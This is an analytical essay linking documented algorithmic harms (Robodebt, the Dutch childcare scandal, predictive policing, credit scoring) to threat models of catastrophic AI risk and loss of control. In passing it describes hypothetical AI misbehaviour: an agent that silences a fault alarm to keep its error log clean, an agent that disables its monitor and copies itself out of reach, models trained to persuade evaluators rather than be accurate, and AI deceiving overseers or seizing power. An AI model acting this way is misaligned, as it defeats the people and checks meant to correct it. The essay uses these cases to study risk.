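# Algorithmic harm to marginalized communities and threat models for catastrophic AI risk

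## Algorithmic harm, catastrophic risk and the question that links them

Algorithmic harm is loss or injury caused jointly by an automated decision system and the institution that uses it. Governments, police forces and lenders have used such systems for decades, mostly for routine administrative work such as flagging benefit claims or scoring loan applications. Public inquiries, courts and researchers have documented how some of these systems hurt large numbers of people, most of them poor or from minorities. A separate literature covers catastrophic risk from AI, which is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger. No AI system has yet caused harm of that size, so researchers have to work out how it might happen from theory, laboratory experiments and smaller failures. The question that links the two subjects is how much those smaller failures can teach us about catastrophic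 risk.

Four cases supply most of the evidence. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme of the late 2010s, automatically calculated that welfare recipients had been overpaid and owed money back. Hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients got debt notices, and many did not owe the money. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, or who will take part in it, and police departments direct patrols accordingly. The extra stops and searches have fallen mainly on neighbourhoods that police already watched closely, which in the United States are often Black and Latino. Lenders use credit scores, which rank people by how likely they are to repay, to decide whether to grant a loan and at what price. This disadvantages people with short or patchy borrowing records, including many migrants and members of minorities. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax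 authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which parents' claims officials would check for fraud. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, and families with low incomes or a migration background suffered most.

### Harm and the people who bear it

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 papers and frameworks and sorts the harms found in them into five types. Allocative harm, the loss of money, services or opportunities, is the main type in the four cases above. The others are demeaning portrayals of a group, worse performance for some users than for others, harm between people (such as online stalking) and damage to society at large. The paper attributes harm to technical components and social power acting together, which is why the institution belongs in the definition. For example,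 when a program flags a mother's benefit claim, she loses money only once an office stops her payments and declines to reopen the file.

Shelby and colleagues define marginalized communities as those that face structural forms of social exclusion. These groups have little power to refuse, contest or correct decisions made about them, which is the feature of their exclusion that matters most for tracing how a failure continues unchecked. A well-off borrower turned down by one bank can try another or hire a lawyer, while a person on welfare has only one welfare office. Sometimes the people affected do not know that there is a decision to contest. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites a health algorithm that led to too few referrals for Black patients, and a patient can hardly appeal without knowing that a referral was considered.

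### Catastrophe, misalignment and loss of control

Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about where it begins. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of the scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, though they count everyone affected and not only the dead. Their historical examples include the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. None of the four cases comes near either threshold, so any lesson they hold for catastrophe must come from how they happened.

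Existential risks are catastrophic risks that would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, for example through a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. Grey and Segerie point out that these risks must be prevented because nobody could learn from the failure afterwards. This is a large part of the reason to study lesser failures.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had drawn the wrong general lesson from its training. Misalignment can also arise because developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment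 the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

An automated system can do great harm without being misaligned in this sense. A debt-collection program may do exactly what its ministry wants and still ruin people who owe nothing. Bengio and colleagues allow a broader reading, in which the relevant intentions may be those of a particular community or of society as a whole, and the program would then count as misaligned. The narrower reading has the advantage of distinguishing between a machine that departs from its instructions and an institution that gave bad ones, two problems with different remedies.

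Definitions of loss of control vary even more. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish an active form, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. An agent that disables its monitor and copies itself to servers its developers cannot reach would be an active case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) traces the passive form to competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions. It also defines loss of control in general more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer what a system does.

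In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in terms of people instead of machines: people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose that ability through AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. By this definition, a family whose benefits stop and who cannot get a hearing has lost control of part of its life. But nobody had lost control of the *system*, because the government could have switched the program off at any time. Anyone who cites the four cases as early instances of AI loss of control is therefore relying on the broader sense of the term. In the narrower and more common sense, loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, and whether the cases bear on that is still an open question.

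### What a threat model looks like

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), it describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) stays close to this meaning. It uses threat modeling to work out how people might misuse a powerful model, and therefore how capable a model must be before extra safeguards apply. Chin objects that the term implies an attacker, although some AI risks have none, and prefers "risk pathway modeling". The objection is fair, and it also applies to the four cases. The Dutch tax authority case, for example, involved no attacker. In the wider usage, a threat model doesn't require an attacker. It is a stated chain from a hazard through specific failures to a harm, which people use to decide what to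 test and guard against.

Chin's own models name a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyberattacks, these are a model with offensive skills, an attack, and damage to infrastructure or supply chains. That leaves out why nobody noticed in time and why nobody put things right, and two more links supply it. Here is an invented example with all five:

1. **Hazard.** A grid operator gives an AI agent permission to change the software that runs a regional electricity network. In training, the agent has learned to pursue an empty error log instead of a healthy network.
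2. **Event.** The agent switches off a fault alarm, which keeps the log empty.
3. **Missed detection.** Engineers check the agent's work by reading the log, and find nothing wrong.
4. **Blocked correction.** A technician notices odd voltages and wants to go back to manual operation, but the company has let go the staff who knew how.
5. **Harm.** A real fault spreads, and several million people lose power for weeks in winter.

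A person can check each link when it is written this way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends breaking pathways into discrete, measurable steps for this reason and so that risk managers can estimate probabilities. Suppose the agent disables an alarm in 1 deployment in 100, engineers fail to notice half the time, and correction then fails 1 time in 5. If we assume for simplicity that a serious fault always follows, the chain completes in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 of deployments, or 1 in 1,000.

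Multiplying the figures is only valid if each one is the probability of that step *given* the steps before it. Estimating the steps separately can make the risk look lower than it is. In the example, the engineers read the log that the agent has learned to keep empty. They may catch half of all faults and still miss nearly every fault of this kind, in which case the answer is closer to 1 in 500.

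### When a mechanism carries over

A mechanism is a causal process that produces the same kind of result wherever its conditions hold. Evidence about weak oversight in a benefits office is also evidence about weak oversight of an AI agent if the two share a mechanism, but not if they merely resemble each other.

Researchers on causal inference treat this as a problem of external validity: does a causal conclusion from one set of conditions hold under another? *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) separates generalising from a sample to the population it came from, which is the easier task, from transporting a finding to a different population. The step from welfare software to advanced AI is of the harder kind. The standard formal theory of transport offers little help with it, because that theory assumes that both settings share the same variables and causal structure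 and differ only in known mechanisms. Nobody can draw up such a diagram for a tax office and an AI laboratory. What remains is a more informal standard, with three tests:

- The evidence must identify the cause of the harm, and not merely show that harm followed when a system arrived.
- The conditions under which that cause operates must hold in the new setting.
- Nothing new in that setting may cancel the effect, or swamp it so that something else determines the outcome.

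Suppose a study found that officials approved nearly everything their benefits software recommended. They may have had only three minutes per file, they may have trusted the software, or their managers may have punished disagreement. Comparing offices with different caseloads could help to settle which. If the cause was lack of time, the next question is whether reviewers at a company that runs AI agents also face more output than they can read, and in many companies they probably do. It is harder to tell whether something else in the new setting would cancel or outweigh the effect. A second AI system that reads everything and passes on only the suspicious items might give reviewers enough time. Misleading accounts that an agent writes of its own work might matter far more than time pressure, since they would also fool a reviewer with all day to spend.

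This is awkwardly circular, because knowing that the conditions hold in the new setting requires already knowing a good deal about it, and someone who knew enough would not need the comparison. Philosophers of science call this the extrapolator's circle and have mostly discussed it in relation to animal experiments. *Models and mechanisms* proposes a way out called comparative process tracing. The investigator traces the mechanism stage by stage in the animal, then compares it with the human process only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ, which requires only partial knowledge of the human case. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, thinks many difficulties in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation. The problem is worse for catastrophic risk because some of the systems people worry about do not exist yet, so nobody can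 inspect even a few stages of how they work.

In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) find it highly questionable to use evidence about mechanisms to support extrapolating a result, but think that using it to rule out an extrapolation can be reliable. If they are right, failing any of the three tests is a strong reason to doubt a comparison, while a comparison that passes all three can be included in a threat model but still needs direct evidence from AI systems.

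### How two research communities formed

Few people have been well placed to make such comparisons, because different communities came to work on harms from deployed systems and on catastrophic risk. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the formal beginnings of both communities to the mid-2010s. AI safety took its early questions from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how that concern became linked with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. AI ethics came out of research on the social effects of algorithms and grew faster as deployed systems did visible damage.

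*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a technical agenda on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. It expressed strong support for work on fairness and privacy but addressed another class of problem. Separate institutions for safety and ethics followed. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group, to August 2016 and the AI Now Institute, which studies social effects, to November 2017. The main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, date from 2018, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that safety still had no independent conference, and its researchers met at workshops inside larger ones.

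By 2023 the disagreement was public. Silva quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the complaints on both sides. Those focused on ethics object that speculative risks draw money and attention away from people already suffering harm, while those focused on safety object that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

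### Four views

There are four competing views of what the record of algorithmic harm implies about catastrophe. The most direct is that documented harms show how control of AI fails, because the weak checks that let a welfare program keep running would also let a far more capable system keep running. A second view is that smaller harms can add up to catastrophe by weakening institutions until an ordinary shock is enough to break them. Silva and other critics argue that the usual definition of catastrophe leaves some people out, and so classifies as "bias" harms that were already catastrophic for those who lived through them. The fourth view, which opposes the other three, is that advanced AI fails in ways these cases cannot show, especially if a system deceives the people responsible for checking it.

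## The view that documented harms show how control of AI fails

Researchers can study how control of an AI system fails through laboratory experiments or through the automated systems that institutions have already used. The experiments test the right kind of AI, but in artificial conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 of them, covering eight properties that could make an AI agent hard to control, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers. None had high external validity, so the results may not hold in real use. This may never change for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test, such as releasing an agent onto the internet to see whether it can evade its developers, would itself be dangerous.

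The record of algorithmic harm has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Most of the software was simple by today's standards, but it ran for years in institutions with budgets, deadlines, managers who disliked bad news and complaints from the public. It is the only large record of real institutions trying to control automated decisions. Courts and public inquiries have examined parts of it closely enough to establish which safeguards existed, who was responsible for them and what those people did.

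The argument is that a more capable AI system will still depend on institutions to catch its mistakes. If an office cannot catch the errors of a simple program that does not hide them, it will probably do no better with a system whose errors are harder to see. Sometimes the same institution will oversee both. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) describes police forces under pressure to adopt general-purpose AI for report writing and other paperwork. It warns that these systems' outputs are hard to verify and that existing oversight structures cannot detect failure.

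A sceptic can answer that institutions are careless with welfare claims because the claimants have little power, and would take far more care over a system that could kill thousands of people. The fact that nuclear power stations get more inspection than benefits offices gives this some support. But it is still a guess about how institutions behave, and it can be checked against some cases where lives were at risk.

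### Safeguards that nobody used

A 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues listed five technical problems behind AI accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matched each of three of these problems to real cases to see whether its technical definition captured what had gone wrong.

One of the problems is safe exploration, which is how a system can learn by trial and error without doing serious damage. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Raji and Dobbe's example is cars whose makers collected training data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chin and colleagues note that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly as a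 pedestrian. Uber had put a human operator in the car for this kind of situation, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior and warn them, but rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

The other crash they cite happened in May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment but did nothing, and died. Investigators blamed overreliance on automation and found that checking the driver's attention through the steering wheel did not keep the driver engaged. Researchers call a system safely interruptible if a person can stop it when necessary. The Tesla met that definition, but this did not prevent the crash.

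The problem of negative side effects concerns damage to things that the designer left out of the system's objective. In the original example, a robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Raji and Dobbe object that in real cases the designer often knows what could be damaged, and the damage falls on someone else. Netflix ran a contest to improve its recommendations, and a class action accused it of exposing customers' private records. Netflix gave in, but US law protects video records unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have done so as readily without that legal pressure. They also mention facial recognition, which developers train on millions of people's faces, and the poorly paid workers who label graphic material for AI companies. In these examples nothing behaved unexpectedly, and the companies gained while people with less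 power were harmed.

Scalable oversight, the last of the three, is the problem of supervising a system when proper checks are too expensive to make often. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Then US regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The hospital's doctors never trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, and the project closed.

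This is very little evidence. Raji and Dobbe discuss two crashes, a lawsuit and a hospital project, and mention a few other examples in passing. They picked the cases because they fitted the problems, so the paper, which they call an initial investigation, cannot show how often AI accidents have organisational causes. The Watson case is partly evidence against their view, since doctors who refuse to use a tool they distrust are exercising oversight successfully. The crashes also had technical causes. If Uber's software had recognised the woman, the managers' neglect would not have mattered.

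The crashes do show that a safeguard can work as designed and still fail because nobody uses it. Tests of the software alone would miss this. In a threat model, the links for missed detection and blocked correction therefore need evidence about staff and their habits as well as the machine. The crashes also weaken the sceptic's reply, because two well-funded companies let their checks lapse when lives were at stake.

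### Four requirements for control

Raji and Dobbe offer cases without much theory. Chin and colleagues offer the theory. Starting from their definition of control as setting and reaching goals, they draw on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, to work out what that takes. They arrive at four requirements:

1. **Goal setting.** A person or organisation must be able to choose goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
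2. **A control loop.** It must keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on the decision, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.
3. **Requisite variety.** It must have enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment does. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does a powerful heater that someone has locked at half power to save fuel.
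4. **Goal alignment.** Its parts must work towards the goals of the whole. If a company pays its drivers for every parcel they scan at the right address, a driver can scan the parcels and keep them.

All four can fail with AI far below human ability. An organisation that has spent heavily on an automated system may keep pursuing the goals the system was built for, because replacing it would cost too much. The control loop can fail at the sensing stage, as when police used live facial recognition and arrested the wrong people. It can also fail at the decision stage. Chin and colleagues cite COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend, which falsely labelled Black defendants as high-risk. Their example of lost capacity is Klarna, a payments company that gave two-thirds of its customer service chats to an AI assistant and cut its staff. Service got worse, especially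 in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring again. AI can also make the environment harder to deal with. Fake evidence is now easy to produce and hard to check, so a court can lose control of its work even if no AI system gains control of it.

Chin and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their public-sector example of misaligned goals. The tax authority wanted to find fraud, but they write that the model "presumably" optimised for flagging applicants with certain features related to nationality and income. They did not investigate how the model worked. The case would fit their other headings about as well. Officials failed to sense that the parents were innocent, which is a fault in the control loop, and the authority kept to a policy that was ruining people, which is a failure to reset a goal.

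Chin and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. One can say that the seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, or that NASA's goal of frequent launches conflicted with its goal of safe ones. Both descriptions are true, and they suggest different repairs. This makes the framework a good checklist for an investigator, but it does not establish which failure caused a particular harm. The welfare, policing and court cases get only a sentence or two each, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

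The framework is most useful on human oversight, because it explains why adding a person to approve decisions may achieve nothing. If a process is too complex for the person overseeing it, the predictable result is that the person does nothing. One of the examples comes from marketing. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement. The company's investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some of them signed without opening the attachments. (The slogan itself was apparently a later addition that nobody sent up for approval, so even careful readers might have missed it.)

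### The Chancellor Trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that signing without opening the attachment is often sensible. Niu separates formal authority, the right to make the final decision, from governing power, the practical ability to shape it. The person who signs keeps formal authority, but governing power moves to whatever selects the information and writes the draft.

The name comes from imperial China, where emperors ruled through ministers and secretaries, and Niu takes three episodes from its history:

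- **Punishing dissent.** Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the court a deer and called it a horse. He later had the officials who said it was a deer prosecuted, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Niu compares this to language models that learn from human ratings to agree with their users.
- **Controlling the flow of information.** The Tang court wanted military orders to move faster, so it let palace eunuchs carry them. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and therefore which problems seemed urgent. The modern counterpart is software that searches a large archive and passes on only a few documents.
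- **Writing the draft.** The first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, and the paperwork was more than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve in red ink. To reject one, he had to work out an answer from the beginning. A fluent draft by a language model puts an official in the same position.

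To illustrate the Ming case, suppose an official has eight hours to deal with 60 AI-written decisions, and checking one properly takes 40 minutes. However conscientious the official is, they can check only 12, and the other 48 will go out unread. Officials also have a reason not to override the system, since they are personally responsible if they override it and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the system if they follow it. Niu finds the same pattern in the Dutch scandal, where case officers could review each file in theory but could not in practice overcome the presumption of guilt that came with a high-risk label.

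Unlike chancellors and eunuchs, benefits software has no interests of its own. This weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because the argument about the effort of checking doesn't depend on anyone scheming. That argument may apply more strongly to recent AI than to the software in the harm cases, because a risk score leaves an official to write the decision, while a language model can supply the summary of the evidence, the reasoning and the final letter.

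Niu also looks for signs of the trap in national statistics. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, a country should record fewer AI failures as its government becomes more digital. The data cover ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measures failure by whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press reports and similar sources, contains at least one incident for a given country and year. Niu measures digitisation by the previous year's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how far governments have put their services online. The analysis compares each country with itself over time and allows for a steady trend across all ten.

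More digitisation was associated with fewer recorded failures, with an estimated coefficient of −1.0 (standard error 0.5). Since the index runs from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 is associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database has any incident for that country and year. With 80 observations, the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The result from a second statistical model is significant at 5%, but that model can only use countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which leaves six countries and 48 observations. Niu calls the study a "plausibility probe", which seems right.

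The main weakness, which a bigger sample would not remove, is that countries would also record fewer failures if digitisation made their governments better at avoiding them. Niu concedes that the data cannot distinguish the two explanations, but offers two reasons to doubt that digitisation prevents failures. The first is that digitisation had no clear relation to the *number* of incidents per inhabitant (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124), which Niu takes as a sign that it hides failures without reducing their scale. That estimate is too imprecise to settle much, and a count of reported incidents does not measure how many people each one hurt. The second is that the Dutch scandal and Robodebt both happened in highly digitised countries, where harm built up for long periods with little public attention. These cases prove that harm can go unnoticed, but not that a lack of reports usually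 means hidden harm, because a country where all was well would have produced no scandal for Niu to cite.

The two measures are also mismatched. The database covers all AI incidents, including those caused by private companies' products, such as car crashes, and a government's online services seem unlikely to keep those out of the newspapers. A better test would have auditors check a random sample of official decisions, including ones nobody complained about, and compare the errors they find with those that became public. If public reports fell as a government digitised while the true error rate stayed the same, that would support Niu's explanation.

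### Is the link true by definition?

Chin and colleagues write that people lose control all the time, such as when they miss trains or when governments lose elections. An obvious objection is that if missing a train counts as losing control, then a benefits scandal certainly does, and "past harms show how control fails" becomes true by definition. The claim would then have no bearing on loss of control in the narrower sense, where people can no longer direct or correct an AI system. Niu's argument has a similar problem, because if officials lose power whenever they sign something they have not read, most large organisations lost it long before AI.

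The best reply is to describe what happened without using the word "control". Uber's managers could check on their operators and rarely did. Officials who have more drafts than they can read approve some of them unread. Proponents of the view predict that people who supervise advanced AI agents will behave the same way, and this could turn out to be false however "control" is defined. For example, researchers could find that reviewers at AI companies read nearly everything they approve, or that giving them less time does not make them miss more errors.

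Another answer, from Chin and colleagues, is that what matters is whether people can recover. Some failures shrink as people respond to them, and others grow. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a scale that makes a similar distinction, based on how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" is mild and easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can still be stopped, and "strict" loss of control is severe and very hard to stop. The scale was made for AI systems, but by analogy the Dutch scandal would be bounded, because it was disastrous for the families but the state could have ended it at any time.

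Harm cases can therefore provide evidence of how people let a stoppable failure become severe, including how long it takes anyone to notice and who has the power to intervene. They provide much less evidence of how a severe failure becomes impossible to stop. In all four main cases, courts, legislatures or journalists outside the system could still investigate it, and the software did not resist. An AI system that strategically deceived its overseers might prevent such investigations.

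## The view that smaller harms can add up to catastrophe

People who hold the second view think that benefits scandals and similar harms make catastrophe more likely, while those who hold the first view treat them only as a source of information about later failures. They argue that each wrongful debt, stolen identity or convincing fake leaves society a little less able to withstand the next shock, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a catastrophe.

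### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one sudden event causes the catastrophe. Her main illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that takes over the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, political institutions and public trust over a long period, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Greenhouse gases do harm in a similar way, since no single emission matters much but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

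The routes also differ in where harm starts and how it spreads. The paperclip maximiser is a single source of harm that can reach nearly everything. Accumulative risk has many sources, each affecting only part of society. For example, trading programs might disrupt markets, and fake videos might disrupt elections. These local problems become dangerous when they make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh develops the idea in a scenario set in 2040. By then, personalised propaganda and fake images have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power networks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation has survived all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack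 blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in the scenario, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The scenario better supports the weaker claim that earlier harms affect whether people can recover from a disaster. Harms like those in the four main cases also play almost no part in the scenario. It lists discriminatory profiling as a background condition, but no step in the collapse depends on the profiling.

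Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that most governments and economies can keep functioning through a worldwide shock. She presents the scenario as a thought experiment and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis, so for now it is a possible route to catastrophe with no estimated probability.

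### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have long studied why the same shock ruins one community and barely affects another. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, describes risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. UN-SPIDER's *Disaster Risk Management* gives the example of a settlement on a river bank. The flood is the hazard, and it would harm nobody on an empty plain. The people and houses in its path are exposed, and they are more vulnerable if the houses are made of mud brick.

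*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) brings this formula to AI and adds a term for recovery:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The multiplication sign only means that the terms interact, so the formula is not meant for calculation. It is useful because it separates questions that people tend to treat as one. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) argues that research on existential risk has focused too narrowly on preventing hazards and should also consider vulnerabilities and exposures.

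If the hazard is a program that sends out false debt notices, people who claim benefits are exposed to it and people who live on dividends are not. Among those exposed, a family with savings can pay and dispute the debt later, while a family without savings may miss the rent. The ability to cope also depends on having, for example, a relative who can lend money or a legal advice centre that is still open. Marginalized communities tend to be worse off in all these respects. Governments often try out new systems on people who cannot refuse, so these communities encounter the systems early and have the least protection when they go wrong.

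Decades of research show that natural disasters particularly affect the poorest and most marginalised people, according to PreventionWeb. Poverty is both a cause and a consequence of disaster, so harm accumulates within a household. A family that spends its savings on a false debt, for example, has none left for the next emergency. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, apply similar reasoning to whole countries. They expect automation to hit places such as the Philippines hard, because many people there work in call centres and the state may not be able to support them if chatbots take their jobs.

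None of this shows that harm to marginalized people endangers everyone else. PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* distinguishes between intensive risk, which comes from rare, severe events, and extensive risk, which comes from frequent, minor ones. Extensive risk can add up to enormous suffering without becoming intensive risk. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but nobody expects them to bring down civilisation. The accumulative view therefore needs a mechanism by which smaller harms reduce a whole society's ability to cope.

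### How harms could weaken a whole society

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, proposes several such mechanisms. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would have done separately. The threat model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, these will interact to make things much worse, and the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Most of the work falls to the second claim, for which Bales gives four reasons:

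- **Unrest.** If AI increases unemployment and inequality, people who feel shut out may turn against the existing order, and governments that are struggling to hold on to power get less done.
- **Exhaustion.** Dealing with one harm uses up staff and money that another will need. At the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the British health system had little capacity left for anything else.
- **Insulated elites.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix a problem may hardly notice it.
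- **Confusion.** Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong, let alone on what to do.

Marginalized communities also matter to this argument because of the point about elites. Harm that falls first on people whom the powerful rarely meet can last longer and become harder to repair.

The total damage depends heavily on the strength of these interactions. Suppose a first round of harm does 1 unit of damage, and the weakness it causes leads to *r* more units, then *r*² more, and so on. As long as *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and if *r* is 0.9, it is 10. If *r* reaches 1, the damage grows without limit. A society can therefore live with a great deal of AI harm while *r* is low, but a moderate increase in *r* could be disastrous. Neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh estimates *r*. Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible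 enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves aside how AI might make society stronger.

Smaller harms could also contribute to a catastrophe without causing one themselves. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity itself but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI is already a risk factor. For example, recommendation systems that spread falsehoods could make a pandemic harder to contain, and surveillance tools, including predictive policing, could help a repressive government entrench itself. Similarly, Bales argues that a power-seeking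 AI would need less skill to seize control of a society already in crisis. If so, accumulating harms could make a decisive catastrophe easier to bring about.

Harm that accumulates is hard to measure. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn of "trajectory neglect", in which safety assessments tend to look at single outputs and identifiable incidents and so can miss harm that develops over months of use. A feed may contain only acceptable posts and still show someone a narrow range of opinion for years. Averages can also mislead. Beyens and colleagues found that social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents and worse for others, which an overall figure would hide. Similarly, a benefits program that works for 98% of claimants and ruins the rest would look good on average.

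Li and colleagues use the comparison with social media to identify mechanisms worth investigating in AI, not as proof that repeated use does harm. The evidence they report on chatbots is mixed. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy.

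### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without any trigger or visible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because institutions cannot function without human work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

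If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less to bargain with. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. AI systems would also act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Problems in one area would spread to others, as when companies use their profits to influence the governments that regulate them. In the end, people might be unable to influence the future at all, or even to secure food and land. Chin describes a simpler risk pathway, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to survive.

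Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income would only move the problem. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

Welfare recipients are already in something like this position. They rely on the state for income, and the state relies on them for relatively little tax or labour. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we would expect states to treat such people worse than others, and the Australian and Dutch scandals fit that prediction. The fit is loose because welfare recipients can still turn to judges, journalists and legislators, whose work the state does need. In the full scenario, they could turn to few people whose work the state still needed.

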